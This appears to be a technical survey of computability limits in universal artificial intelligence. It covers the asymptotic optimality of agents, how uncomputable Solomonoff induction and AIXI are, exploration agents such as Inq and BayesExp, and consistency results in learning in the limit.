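Legg also showed that a complexity slightly above n is enough. His predictor contains h, the number of programs of at most n bits that keep printing forever. To predict the bit after the first k, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts the last of these bits from a program whose first k bits match the data. For large k, only the programs that print forever get that far, so the predictor has found exactly these programs and never waits for one that has stopped printing.

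Writing down h takes about n + 1 bits, plus a small overhead. Given h, the predictor can do what the undecidability of the consistency test otherwise prevents. No algorithm can compute h from n. If one could, the predictor would need only the roughly log n bits that specify n, which is too few for large n. To cover all programs of up to 1,000 bits, a designer would need about 1,000 bits of information that no general method can supply.

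Lattimore and Hutter's environment also contains little more than a copy of the policy it defeats, so Legg's lower bound also applies to agents. A computable policy that does well in every environment up to some complexity must itself have roughly that complexity.

### Random bits do not help

These impossibility proofs for agents assume that the policy always chooses the same action after the same history. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with a random number generator could be weakly asymptotically optimal, though they thought it unlikely.

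The nearest published answer concerns the strong standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) state in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. They say that a simple modification extends the 2011 proof to random policies, but they do not give the modification. Legg describes a suitable one for prediction. A program can simulate a randomising predictor, estimate its probabilities and print the symbol that the predictor is less likely to predict. The predictor then does no better than random guessing.

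Applying this idea to actions answers the question from 2011. The argument that follows is an original derivation and not a published theorem.

Let π be a computable policy that uses random bits and that, on every history, chooses left or right with probability 1. Define an environment whose program does the following at each step:

1. Simulate π on more and more sequences of coin tosses, until the sequences that have not yet led to an action have a total probability below 0.1. This gives an estimate, correct to within 0.1, of the probability that π presses left.
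2. If the estimate is at most 0.5, pay 1 for left and 0 for right. Otherwise, pay 1 for right and 0 for left.

The program always returns an answer, so the environment is deterministic and computable. The policy π takes the rewarded action with probability at most 0.6, so its expected reward at each step is at most 0.6. Another policy could take the rewarded action every time and receive 1. Since a value is a weighted average of rewards, π's expected shortfall from the optimal value is at least 0.4 at every step, whatever the discount function. If the average shortfall tended to zero with probability 1, its expectation would too, but that expectation is always at least 0.4. So π is not weakly asymptotically optimal.

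The margin of 0.1 is there because an algorithm can approximate two probabilities but can't always determine which is smaller. If both are exactly one half, more precise estimates never rule out a small difference between them. A smaller margin brings the limit of 0.6 closer to 0.5.

The argument needs a repair for policies that depend on earlier coin tosses not recorded in the history. The agent of Theorem 11 has such a policy, since an earlier toss determines whether it is in the middle of a burst. The environment's program then has to estimate the probability of the next action given the actions so far, which requires dividing by the probability of those actions. If that probability is zero, the program may search forever for a positive lower bound, and the environment would produce no further output.

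The program can avoid this by simulating a slightly different policy. Before the first step, this policy commits either to choosing every action by fair coin toss, with probability 0.1, or to following π, with probability 0.9. Every sequence of actions now has a positive probability, so the program always returns an answer. The expected reward of this mixed policy is at most 0.6. Since the mixed policy follows π with probability 0.9, the expected reward of π is at most 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, which still leaves a shortfall of at least a third.

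So random bits remove only one of the two obstacles to running the first-consistent-model agent. The other, the search for a consistent environment, is enough to prevent any computable policy from matching the agent's guarantee.

### Classes that an algorithm can list

Lattimore and Hutter respond to their own theorem by pointing out that an environment built to defeat one particular policy is unlikely to occur. They also show that their agent can run on a computer with a random number generator if every environment in the class is computable and an algorithm can list the class. Each listed program then always returns an output, so every check of a model against the observed data finishes.

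Their example is an infinite class of finite-state Markov decision processes, environments where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The transitions are deterministic and the rewards are rational numbers. The class contains both models of the two-button machine. Model A has one state. Model B has four states, one each for zero, one and two right presses in a row, and one for when the reward is unlocked.

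Any environment in which an agent using such a list fails must be missing from the list. The derivation about random bits therefore gives another proof that no algorithm can list all computable environments. If one could, the agent using that list would be a computable policy with random bits that is weakly asymptotically optimal for the whole class, which is impossible.

### Optimism instead of random bursts

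On a finite list, an agent can also explore much more efficiently. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) study an agent that starts with a finite class of deterministic environments containing the true one. Among the models that the history has not contradicted, it picks the one in which some policy achieves the highest value. It follows that policy until a percept contradicts the model, then drops every contradicted model and picks again. The article builds on the same researchers' *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), which covers finite classes and compact ones, which finitely many models can approximate to any chosen accuracy.

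On the two-button machine with γ = 0.9, model A predicts a total discounted reward of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Model B predicts three steps without reward and then 1 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29. The optimistic agent therefore tries B first and presses right four times. If the fourth press gives a reward of 1, the agent has found the better reward. If it gives no reward, the agent drops B and presses left from then on. Either way, it finds the best policy within four steps, whereas the 2011 agent would have to wait for a lucky burst.

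This works in general because the true environment is among the candidates, so the chosen model predicts at least as much reward as the agent could get in the true environment. As long as the percepts match the model, the agent receives the predicted reward, so a wrong model does no harm if the percepts never contradict it. Because the class is finite, contradictions eventually stop, and from then on the agent acts optimally.

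Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of mistakes. The agent's value can be more than ε below the best achievable only during a short stretch before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one model and never the true one, so with |M| models the number of such steps is at most

(|M| − 1) · log(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

Here the value is the total discounted reward, which can reach 10 when γ = 0.9. With 100 models and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 4,560 steps. No comparable bound exists for the 2011 agent.

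The bound grows in proportion to the number of models, which is a problem for large classes. Sunehag and Hutter reduce it for environments that combine separate laws, each of which predicts part of the next percept. Suppose a percept consists of 20 binary features that never change. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) such environments, but only 40 laws, one for each possible value of each feature. An agent that drops laws instead of whole environments encounters at most 20 contradictions.

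In a random environment, a single percept may not contradict a model, so the agent drops a model when its likelihood falls below a fixed fraction z of the highest likelihood in the class M. The chance of ever dropping the true model is then at most z(|M| − 1), or about 1% for 100 models and z = 0.0001.

For an infinite list of models, Sunehag and Hutter let the agent start with a few and add more over time. If the number of models grows slowly enough compared with the number of steps, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments. Adding models more slowly means fewer mistakes later but delays adding the true one. To cover all computable environments, the agent would again need a list that no algorithm can produce.

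Even a finite list does not protect the agent from traps. Sunehag and Hutter discuss two environments in which one action leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest forever. The actions' roles are reversed between the two environments, so no agent can know which action is safe before it acts. Sunehag and Hutter suggest first excluding every action that would be disastrous under some model, but in this example that rule excludes both actions.

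### Limits that do not come from computation

The remaining parts of Theorem 8 apply even to policies that no computer could run. If the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments (part 1).

The proof uses the two-button machine. Suppose model A is the true environment and the policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Long runs of right presses reduce reward, so the policy makes none after some step T. Now consider an environment that is identical up to step T, but in which a long run of right presses after T leads to a reward of 1. The policy receives the same percepts and keeps collecting at most 0.5. Pressing right throughout would be worth at least 0.75, so the shortfall stays at 0.25 or more. This argument does not apply to the weak standard, which allows the agent to keep exploring.

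Part 3 shows that even the weak standard is too strict for a very far-sighted agent. With weights γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights from step t onwards add up to 1/t, so at any step t, half of the remaining weight lies on rewards from step 2t onwards. In some environments, a valuable reward comes only after a run of right presses from step t to step 2t. If the agent keeps making such runs, each one lowers its average value by a fixed amount. If it eventually stops, it misses the reward in some environment. Lattimore and Hutter expect Theorem 11 to extend to agents whose horizon grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of time.

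### A strongly optimal agent

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the shortfall of their agent Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) tends to zero in every computable environment, including random ones. This theorem does not contradict Part 1, because Inq tosses fresh coins at every step.

The proof of part 1 needs a step T after which the policy never again makes a long run of right presses. A random policy may have no such step. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring for good, even though that probability tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues define value as an expectation over the agent's future coin tosses, so a small chance of exploring lowers it only slightly. In the 2011 definition, value depends on the rewards the agent actually collects, so it drops whenever a long burst of exploration begins.

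Inq starts with a prior weight for every computable environment and updates the weights as percepts arrive. Usually it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. At each step it also considers *expeditions*, which are plans for the next m steps that maximise the information it expects to gain about which environment is the true one. It takes the next action of an m-step expedition with probability

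min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain },

where η is a constant. Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition, and must decide to continue at each of the m steps. If it had to finish, its value would fall sharply every time a long expedition began.

The prior is chosen to have finite entropy, so the total information that Inq can expect to gain is finite. The expected gain from expeditions of every length therefore tends to zero, and the probability of exploring falls with it. Once even the most informative expeditions would reveal almost nothing, the mixture must predict the results of every plan of a given length almost correctly, so Inq can choose a nearly optimal plan. Tying exploration to information gain also solves the problem with separate exploratory steps. On a fixed 1/n schedule, runs of exploration eventually stop whether or not the agent has learned anything.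 Inq's chance of taking the next step of an expedition may be small, but it tends to zero only if the expected information gain does.

The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for any ε there is a fixed number of steps beyond which future rewards never carry more than a share ε of the total weight. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) do not. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that strong optimality is impossible without a bounded horizon.

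Inq is not computable either, but it would be for a finite class of computable environments. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in simulated grids, where the agent had to find a cell that dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. They compared it with Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to its current weight and acts on it. Averaged over 50 runs, the two performed about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, and Inq did better on a 20 × 20 grid. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling acts randomly whenever the model it has drawn places the reward beyond its planning horizon of six steps, whereas Inq keeps looking for unvisited cells.

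## How far the universal agents lie beyond computation

A diagonal argument shows that no computable policy can match the universal agents in every computable environment, but it does not show how uncomputable those agents are. Leike and Hutter addressed this in two 2015 papers by placing the Solomonoff prior, AIXI and several related agents in the arithmetical hierarchy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), a journal version, combines and revises the results. The most important level is Δ₂, the limit-computable level.

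### Removing silent programs makes the prior harder

The Solomonoff prior M includes programs that print the data so far and then stop printing. The variant M̄ counts only programs that print forever. For each quantity, the table gives the level of the problem of comparing it with a given fraction q.

| Prior | Probability of a string x | Probability of a continuation, given x |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁, not Δ₁ | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ |
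| M̄ | Π₂, not Δ₂ | Δ₃, not Σ₂ or Π₂ |

An agent that predicts needs the right-hand column. The probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). An algorithm can approach both numbers from below, but the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall along the way. Suppose the programs that have finished so far give M(x) ≥ 0.04 and M(x1) ≥ 0.03, a ratio of 0.75. If another program then prints x followed by 0 and raises the bound on M(x) to 0.06, the ratio falls to 0.5. The estimates converge to the true probability, but none of them is a reliable upper or lower bound on it.

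Sterkenburg found a short proof that the conditional probability is not in Σ₁. Suppose an algorithm could confirm that M gives the next bit a probability above one half of being 1 whenever this is true. Starting from any string, we could then search for extra bits after which the probability of a 1 is above one half. The search would succeed because this happens after a long enough run of ones. We could add those bits and a 0, then repeat the process. The resulting sequence would be computable, so M would eventually predict it almost perfectly. But M would give the actual next bit a probability below one half at infinitely many places, which is a contradiction.

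M̄ is harder than M because a program counts towards M(x) as soon as it has printed x, but counts towards M̄(x) only if it then keeps printing forever. Formally,

M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy) as n → ∞, summed over all strings y of length n.

As n grows, the sum loses more of the programs that stop printing, so it never rises. M̄(x) is therefore at least q exactly when, for every n and every margin δ > 0, there is a number of computing steps that brings the lower bound on the sum above q − δ. This condition has the form "for all, there is", so it is in Π₂.

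To show that no easier definition works, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine. Its program pₙ, which has weight 2^(−(n+2)), prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then another zero each time it succeeds at the next in an infinite series of searches. All the machine's other programs come in pairs of equal weight that print opposite bits, so for n = 3 the pairs contribute equally to 11110 and its opposite, 00001. The difference between M̄(11110) and M̄(00001) is then 1/32 if every search succeeds and 0 if one fails. An algorithm that converged on M̄ would eventually distinguish 1/32 from 0 and could settle any Π₂ question in the limit, which is impossible. The proof covers only machines built this way, though Leike and Hutter expect the result to hold for all universal machines.

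An agent can instead use Solomonoff's normalisation, which keeps the silent programs but rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols at each step so that they add up to one. The normalised prior is limit computable and predicts as well as M.

### Where AIXI stands

AIXI must make predictions and also choose the best action. The next table gives the lowest levels at which Leike and Hutter could place its policy. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always less than ε below the best achievable.

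| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with discounting, original value function | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with discounting, recursive value function | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never goes silent | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

The last row assumes a computable discount function, which lets the agent find an ε-optimal action by looking far enough ahead that later rewards hardly matter. AIXI's optimal policy is incomputable whichever universal machine is used to define it.

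AIXI must be harder than computable, but how much harder is less clear. For some universal machines, even ε-optimal AIXI with the original discounted value function is Π₂-hard, meaning that its actions encode the answers to all Π₂ questions, so it is not limit computable. For optimal AIXI with the recursive value function, the published lower bound is only Σ₁, which leaves open whether that agent is limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove Π₂-hardness for an agent that uses a different mixture of environments, and their proof depends on ties.

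### Ties between actions

Suppose an agent estimates the values of a left and a right button, and the estimates converge to the true values as it computes longer. If the true values differ, the estimate for the better button eventually stays higher. If they are equal, both buttons are equally good, but the estimates may overtake each other forever, and the agent's choice may never settle.

Leike and Hutter's construction can make an optimal agent's choice depend on an open problem such as the twin prime conjecture. Take models numbered 0, 1, 2, …, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. In every model, pressing right leads to a reward of 1 at every step. In model i, pressing left leads to the same rewards if there is a pair of twin primes above i. Otherwise, the model searches forever and returns nothing. Pressing right is therefore worth 1, and pressing left is worth 1 if there are infinitely many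 pairs and slightly less if there are not. An optimal agent that prefers left in a tie presses left exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes.

A wrong choice here would lose almost no value. Because 1,000,000,007 and 1,000,000,009 are both prime, left gives the full reward in at least the first billion models, so its value is less than 2^(−1,000,000,000) below that of right.

An agent that accepts small losses can ignore such differences. It keeps its current choice until another action's estimated value is ahead by a fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, the agent changes its choice only finitely often. Losses from successive steps add up, so the margin has to shrink at each step, for example by half, to keep the total below ε. Accepting these losses lowers the policy by one level in every row of the table. The tolerance ε can also tend to zero over time at any computable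 rate, so Leike and Hutter don't consider the restriction to ε-optimal policies serious.

### Futures that end

The original discounted AIXI is one level higher because of how Hutter defined value. His definition sums the expected rewards over the first m steps, counting only histories that last all m steps, and then takes the limit as m grows, so rewards count only in histories that never end.

Suppose pressing left gives a reward of 1, after which the environment produces no further output. Pressing right gives a reward of 0.01 and none after that, but the environment continues forever. No history that begins with left continues forever, so the original definition gives left a value of 0. The agent therefore presses right and fails to maximise its expected reward.

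The recursive value function adds the reward at each step to the discounted value of what follows, so any reward the agent receives counts, whatever happens later. Left is then worth 100 times as much as right. This definition is also easier to compute. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so an algorithm can approach the total from below. Under the original definition, looking further ahead can also remove rewards already counted, because a history may end. The algorithm must then check every horizon, just as it must check every length n for M̄.

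The two definitions agree if the environment never stops producing percepts. AIXI's mixture ξ always includes programs that do stop, so the choice of definition matters for AIXI. With the recursive definition and a small tolerance for error, AIXI is limit computable.

### Whether silence means death or ignorance

The recursive value function treats a silent program as a world that ends. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this with another interpretation, in which the program has merely failed to predict what comes next. Both concern the semimeasure loss,

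L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa),

the probability that ν assigns to x but to none of its continuations. If L(x) is the probability of death, the agent has to assign a value to histories that stop. If L(x) represents ignorance, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter then value a policy by its expected reward under the worst of these distributions, which they calculate with a tool called the Choquet integral.

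If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. Otherwise they can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment goes silent instead. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If silence is death, always choosing action 2 is worth

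2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better. If silence is ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 then guarantees a total of 1 and adds an expected 1/3 from the extra rewards, for a value of 4/3, so action 2 is better.

The interpretations also differ in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under the ignorance interpretation, an algorithm can approach a policy's value from below for a broad class of nonnegative utility functions. Bounded negative rewards are no obstacle, because adding a constant to every reward can make them all nonnegative and raises every policy's value equally. Under the death interpretation, adding the constant makes staying alive more attractive. If every reward is negative or zero, each newly discovered way for a history to continue lowers the estimate, so an algorithm can approach the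 value from above but, in general, not from below.

This does not make AIXI easier to compute. Leike and Hutter's result for ε-optimal policies requires only that the value be limit-computable, and updating on a history often makes it impossible to approximate from below anyway.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-justified normalisation. Another way to fill in the missing probability is to use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs' output probabilities.

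An agent that seeks knowledge can choose an uninformative action if the probabilities of its percepts sum to less than one and are not normalised. In an example by Leike and Hutter, an agent considers two equally likely environments and chooses the action whose percept has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Action α returns, with probability 0.1, a percept that reveals which environment is the true one. Action β returns 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments, which reveals nothing. Without normalisation, the formula gives α about 0.43 bits and β 0.5 bits, so the agent chooses β. With normalisation, α has one bit and β has zero, so the agent chooses α.

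### A reward that depends on the halting problem

An ε-optimal AIXI does not have to detect ties, but it may still have to solve the halting problem. Theorem 17 of Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on AIXI shows that there is a universal machine for which every policy whose value is within 1/9 of the optimum solves the halting problem.

The construction starts with an environment ν that behaves exactly like the usual mixture ξ until the observations encode a number n as a run of ones followed by a zero. The agent can then take action α, which gives a reward of 1/2 from then on, or action β, which makes ν run the n-th program on a list. If that program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 from then on, but if it never halts, ν never returns another percept.

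The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ.

It is still universal, because it contains ξ and therefore every environment in the class. ν contributes 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 to the value of β if the program halts and 0 if it does not, and it contributes 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 to the value of α. The values under ξ are unknown but lie between 0 and 1, so they can change the difference between the two actions' values by at most 1/8.

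- If the program halts, β is better by at least 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.
- If it never halts, α is better by at least 1/4 − 0 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Since 1/8 is more than 1/9, any policy within 1/9 of the best takes β exactly when the program halts. This calculation is conservative, since the difference is at least 1/5 if we rescale the weights to 4/5 and 1/5 so that they add up to one.

The right action is still limit computable, because the halting problem is. The hardness result depends on giving ν a weight of 1/2. Under a different universal machine, its weight might be one in a billion, and then a wrong choice after this history would reduce the value by far less than 1/9. The theorem therefore rules out a computable ε-optimal policy for some universal machines, but not for every machine and every ε.

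### BayesExp

AIXI may stop exploring too early, so even an exact version is not weakly asymptotically optimal. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Tor Lattimore introduced BayesExp, an agent that adds exploration. At each step t, BayesExp calculates how much information about the true environment it expects to gain from the best exploratory plan. If this exceeds a threshold εₜ, it follows the plan for H steps, where H is the number of steps after which future rewards carry at most a share εₜ of the remaining weight. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy that maximises expected reward under ξ.

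BayesExp is in Δ₃, and Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable, because it relies on optimal policies. They therefore replace these with approximate ones. At step t, the modified agent uses a reward-seeking policy within 2^(−t) of the best and an exploratory policy within εₜ/2 of the best. This agent is limit computable, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, if εₜ is computable, never rises and tends to zero, and

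H/(t · εₜ) → 0.

This condition keeps exploration rare. If the agent can expect to gain at most C bits in total, it can explore only about C/εₜ times before step t. These explorations take at most about C · H/εₜ steps, or a fraction C · H/(t · εₜ) of the first t steps. With γ = 0.9 and εₜ = 1/√t, an exploration lasts 66 steps at step one million and 110 steps at step ten billion, while the ratio H/(t · εₜ) falls from about 0.07 to about 0.001. When the agent is not exploring, little information remains to gain, so the policy that is best under ξ is also nearly best in the true environment.

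### An agent that has to act before it is sure

The modified BayesExp is limit computable, as Leike and Hutter require of any ideal agent. But an agent has to act at some point, and nothing signals that its latest guess at the best action is final. Its designer can set a computable limit on how long it computes, such as 2^t steps before action t. Any such limit makes the policy computable, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent loses the modified BayesExp's guarantee of weak asymptotic optimality.

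Limit computability is still a reasonable minimum, since enough computation leads to the right action for any single history, but it is a poor measure of practical value. An optimal agent can fail to be limit computable because of a tie like the one about twin primes, where a mistake makes almost no difference. Even a limit-computable agent may need longer than any computable bound to find an action that matters.

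### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes a related objection to the Solomonoff prior. Critics have long pointed out that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine and is not computable. Defenders reply that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies do not work together, because the approximations need not converge.

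The choice of machine matters because it determines which programs are short. After ten zeros, a prior based on one machine may favour another zero, while a prior based on a more unusual machine may favour a one because "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program there than "all zeros".

This difference fades for the exact priors. Each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their predictions almost surely converge. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also states that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds even with a terrible universal machine. Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1.4|p| errors on a sequence that a program of |p| bits generates. If the program is 500 bits longer on a strange machine, the bound rises by about 700 errors, however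 long the sequence is.

A computable approximation has no such guarantee. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another measure may give that sequence positive probability.

For example, let p′ treat every bit as a fair coin toss, and let p give half its weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After 20 zeros, p assigns a probability above 0.999999 to zeros forever, while p′ still assigns zeros forever probability 0 and gives the next bit even odds. If the zeros continue, the disagreement approaches the maximum. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever p gives positive probability to an event that p′ rules out, p also gives positive probability to the two measures moving towards maximal disagreement on the same data.

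The fair coin is a crude approximation to M, and a defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same events, which would then converge. Neth answers that there would also be a computable sequence to which they all give probability zero, whereas the Solomonoff prior was meant to assume nothing beyond computability.

A referee suggested another reply, in which the approximations are only tools for calculating and the agent's real probabilities are those of the exact prior. Neth accepts that this would avoid the problem if an agent could hold an uncomputable prior, but doubts that a physical agent can represent one or act on it.

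Leike and Hutter's notion of approximation keeps the data fixed and lets the computing time grow, so any two methods that converge on the same prior must eventually agree. Neth considers a single computable measure and lets the data grow. Neth's analysis also applies to an agent that runs a limit-computable method on a computable schedule, because its predictions are then computable too. This holds even if the schedule gives the agent more computing time for each new observation.

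How much this matters depends on which environments the agents expect. Two agents with the same list of computable probability measures, each with a positive weight, will almost surely converge if one of those measures generates the data, even if their weights are very different. If the true environment is missing from the list, they may never agree. Neth thinks this undermines the claim that a computable prior can be universal, but should not trouble subjective Bayesians, who already regard a prior as a substantive assumption about the world.

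## Learners that must be allowed to contradict their data

The agent that acts on the first model that fits its history discards any model that its history contradicts. No algorithm can follow this rule when the models are arbitrary programs. A computable learner could instead keep a hypothesis without checking it, and risk being wrong about values it has already seen. In the 1970s, learning theorists found problems that computable learners can solve only by taking this risk.

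The setting is simpler than an agent's because the learner takes no actions and receives no rewards. It receives the whole-number values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of an unknown computable function f. After each value, it outputs the number of a program as its hypothesis about f.

### Identification in the limit

Mark Gold defined successful learning in papers from 1965 and 1967. A learner *identifies f in the limit* if it changes its hypothesis only finitely often and its final hypothesis is a program that computes f. A class of functions is *learnable in the limit* if a single computable learner identifies every function in it. As with limit-computable questions, there is no signal that the last change has happened.

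Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) explain in their survey *Learning Recursive Functions* that learning by enumeration works for any class of functions that an algorithm can cover with a list of total programs. The learner outputs the first program on the list that reproduces all the values seen so far. As with the first-consistent-model agent, every check ends and the hypothesis eventually stops changing. The learner's final hypothesis reproduces every value of the target function f, whereas the agent can stay wrong about actions it no longer tries.

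If the first correct program is number n on the list, a learner that predicts each value from its current hypothesis can make n errors. For sequences of 0s and 1s, Jānis Barzdin and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a method that makes at most about 4 log₂ n errors. It divides the list into blocks of rapidly growing size and predicts whatever most of the remaining programs in the current block predict. Each error removes at least half of these programs. For n = 1,000,000, the method makes at most 63 errors.

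No computable learner identifies all computable functions, even if it may contradict its data. One class of computable sequences contains those that end in zeros forever, and another contains those whose first value is the number of a program for the whole sequence. Each class is easy to learn, but no learner can learn both. If one could, we could write a program that prints its own number and then zeros until the learner's current hypothesis returns a value for the next place. This must happen eventually, because if the zeros went on forever, the learner would have to settle on a program that returns them. The program then prints a different value and repeats the process. Its output belongs to the second class, but the learner's hypotheses are wrong infinitely often.

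### A class that defeats every consistent learner

A hypothesis is consistent if its program returns every value received so far. A learner can always find such a hypothesis, for example a program that stores the data in a table and returns 0 everywhere else. The difficulty is to be consistent and also converge, because a learner that outputs a new table whenever a value contradicts its current program may never settle on one program.

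Barzdin in 1974 and Lenore and Manuel Blum in 1975 independently reported classes that are learnable in the limit, but not by any learner that is always consistent with its data. Wiehagen and Zeugmann, in *Ignoring Data May be the Only Way to Learn Efficiently*, prove this with a class U of sequences. A sequence belongs to U if it contains a value of 2 or more that is followed only by 0s and 1s, and this value is the number of a program that computes the whole sequence.

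For example, the sequence 7, 3, 0, 812, 0, 1, 1, 0, …, with only zeros and ones after 812, is in U if program 812 computes it. A simple learner identifies every sequence in U by always outputting the latest value of 2 or more. Here its hypotheses are 7, 3, 3, 812, 812, and so on. The learner does not check whether its hypotheses agree with the data. Program 7 may return 5 at the first place, where the learner has just seen a 7, or it may return nothing.

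The proof that every consistent learner fails starts from the fact that any finite sequence is the beginning of some member of U. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program prints the given sequence, then its own number, then zeros. Let S be a computable learner that is consistent on all of U.

1. S must output a consistent hypothesis after every finite sequence, because each one could be the start of a member of U.
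2. Write a program j (with j at least 2) that prints its own number and then uses S to choose each further value.
3. If adding a 0 to the sequence would make S change its hypothesis, j prints 0. Otherwise it prints 1.
4. S changes its hypothesis in the second case too. The program S outputs after an added 0 returns 0 at that place, and the one it outputs after an added 1 returns 1, so they are different programs. Since adding 0 would leave the hypothesis unchanged, adding 1 must change it.

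S therefore changes its hypothesis at every step and never converges. But the sequence consists of j followed by zeros and ones, and program j computes it, so it belongs to U. The simple learner outputs j after the first value and never changes that hypothesis.

Wiehagen and Zeugmann trace the failure to the undecidability of consistency. While its current program is still running on the newest value, a consistent learner cannot determine whether to wait or switch to another program that fits the data. If it always switches, it may never converge. The simple learner avoids the choice by keeping its program without running it.

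Under a weaker rule than full consistency, a hypothesis may give no value for an observed input, but it may not give a wrong one. Rolf Wiehagen proved in 1978 that this rule lets learners succeed on more classes than full consistency does, but still not on every class that is learnable in the limit. Learning some classes therefore requires hypotheses that return wrong values for data the learner already has.

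### Why identification is not enough for an agent

An agent has to act before its hypothesis has settled, and the simple learner's success on U does not help it do that. Suppose the agent's action is to guess the next value of the sequence, and it receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Lattimore and Hutter's diagonal argument works even within U, because for any computable policy, some program j prints its own number and then, at each step, prints whichever of 0 and 1 the policy does not guess.

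The simple learner identifies j at once, but the agent cannot use j to make its guess. If it ran j, j would run the agent's policy, which would run j again, so neither would ever produce an output.

In other environments, a wrong hypothesis does not reduce the agent's reward. If every action always earned the same reward, for example, an agent could hold any model and still act optimally. Gold's criterion does not distinguish between these cases, because it depends only on whether the learner ends with a correct program.

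### Grades of consistency

A learner that must be consistent on a class may still behave badly on data from outside it. The literature distinguishes three consistency requirements, and *Learning and Consistency* (Wiehagen and Zeugmann, 1995) matches each with a different kind of checking algorithm. A class meets a requirement exactly when some programming language, not necessarily a general-purpose one, can express all the functions in the class and has the corresponding kind of checker.

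| Requirement | The learner | The checker |
|---|---|---|
| CONS | Is consistent on data from the class, but may run forever on other data | Is right on data from the class, but may run forever on other data |
| R-CONS | Always stops, and is consistent on data from the class | Always stops, and is right on data from the class |
| T-CONS | Always stops, and is consistent on all data | Always stops, and is right on all data |

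Each step down the table excludes some classes. For the class of sequences whose first value is the number of a program for the sequence, a learner can output that value forever, which satisfies R-CONS, but no learner satisfies T-CONS. In another class, exactly one of the first two values is the number of a correct program. A learner can run both programs until one of them reproduces the data, but on data from outside the class it may run forever. Zeugmann and Zilles show that no learner that always stops can be consistent on the whole class.

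In a general-purpose language, no checker of any of these kinds exists for any non-empty class. But a consistent learner S provides a special language that has one. Its programs are pairs (z, n), where z is an ordinary program that answers at least up to place n, and S outputs z when given those answers. Beyond place n, the pair runs z only as long as S, given the answers so far, keeps outputting z, and after that it gives no answer. To check a pair against data, the algorithm compares the values up to n directly, then runs S again as each later value is added. If S outputs z every time, z must fit the data, because S is consistent. Every function in the class has a pair, because S eventually settles on some z.

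This language may contain silent programs, but they need not prevent a learner from checking hypotheses against data. In a simpler example, each hypothesis is a function whose value at x is the number of steps some program takes on input x. The hypothesis is silent at x if the program never stops on that input. A learner can still check whether the value is 500 by running the program for 500 steps and seeing whether it stops at exactly that point. Because each observed value gives the number of steps to run, consistency with the data is decidable even though halting is not.

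This advantage disappears with binary data. Each place has only two possible values, so a checker could add the waiting times for both and get a limit that does not depend on the data. Zeugmann and Zilles report that, for sequences of 0s and 1s, T-CONS contains only classes that a list of total programs can cover.

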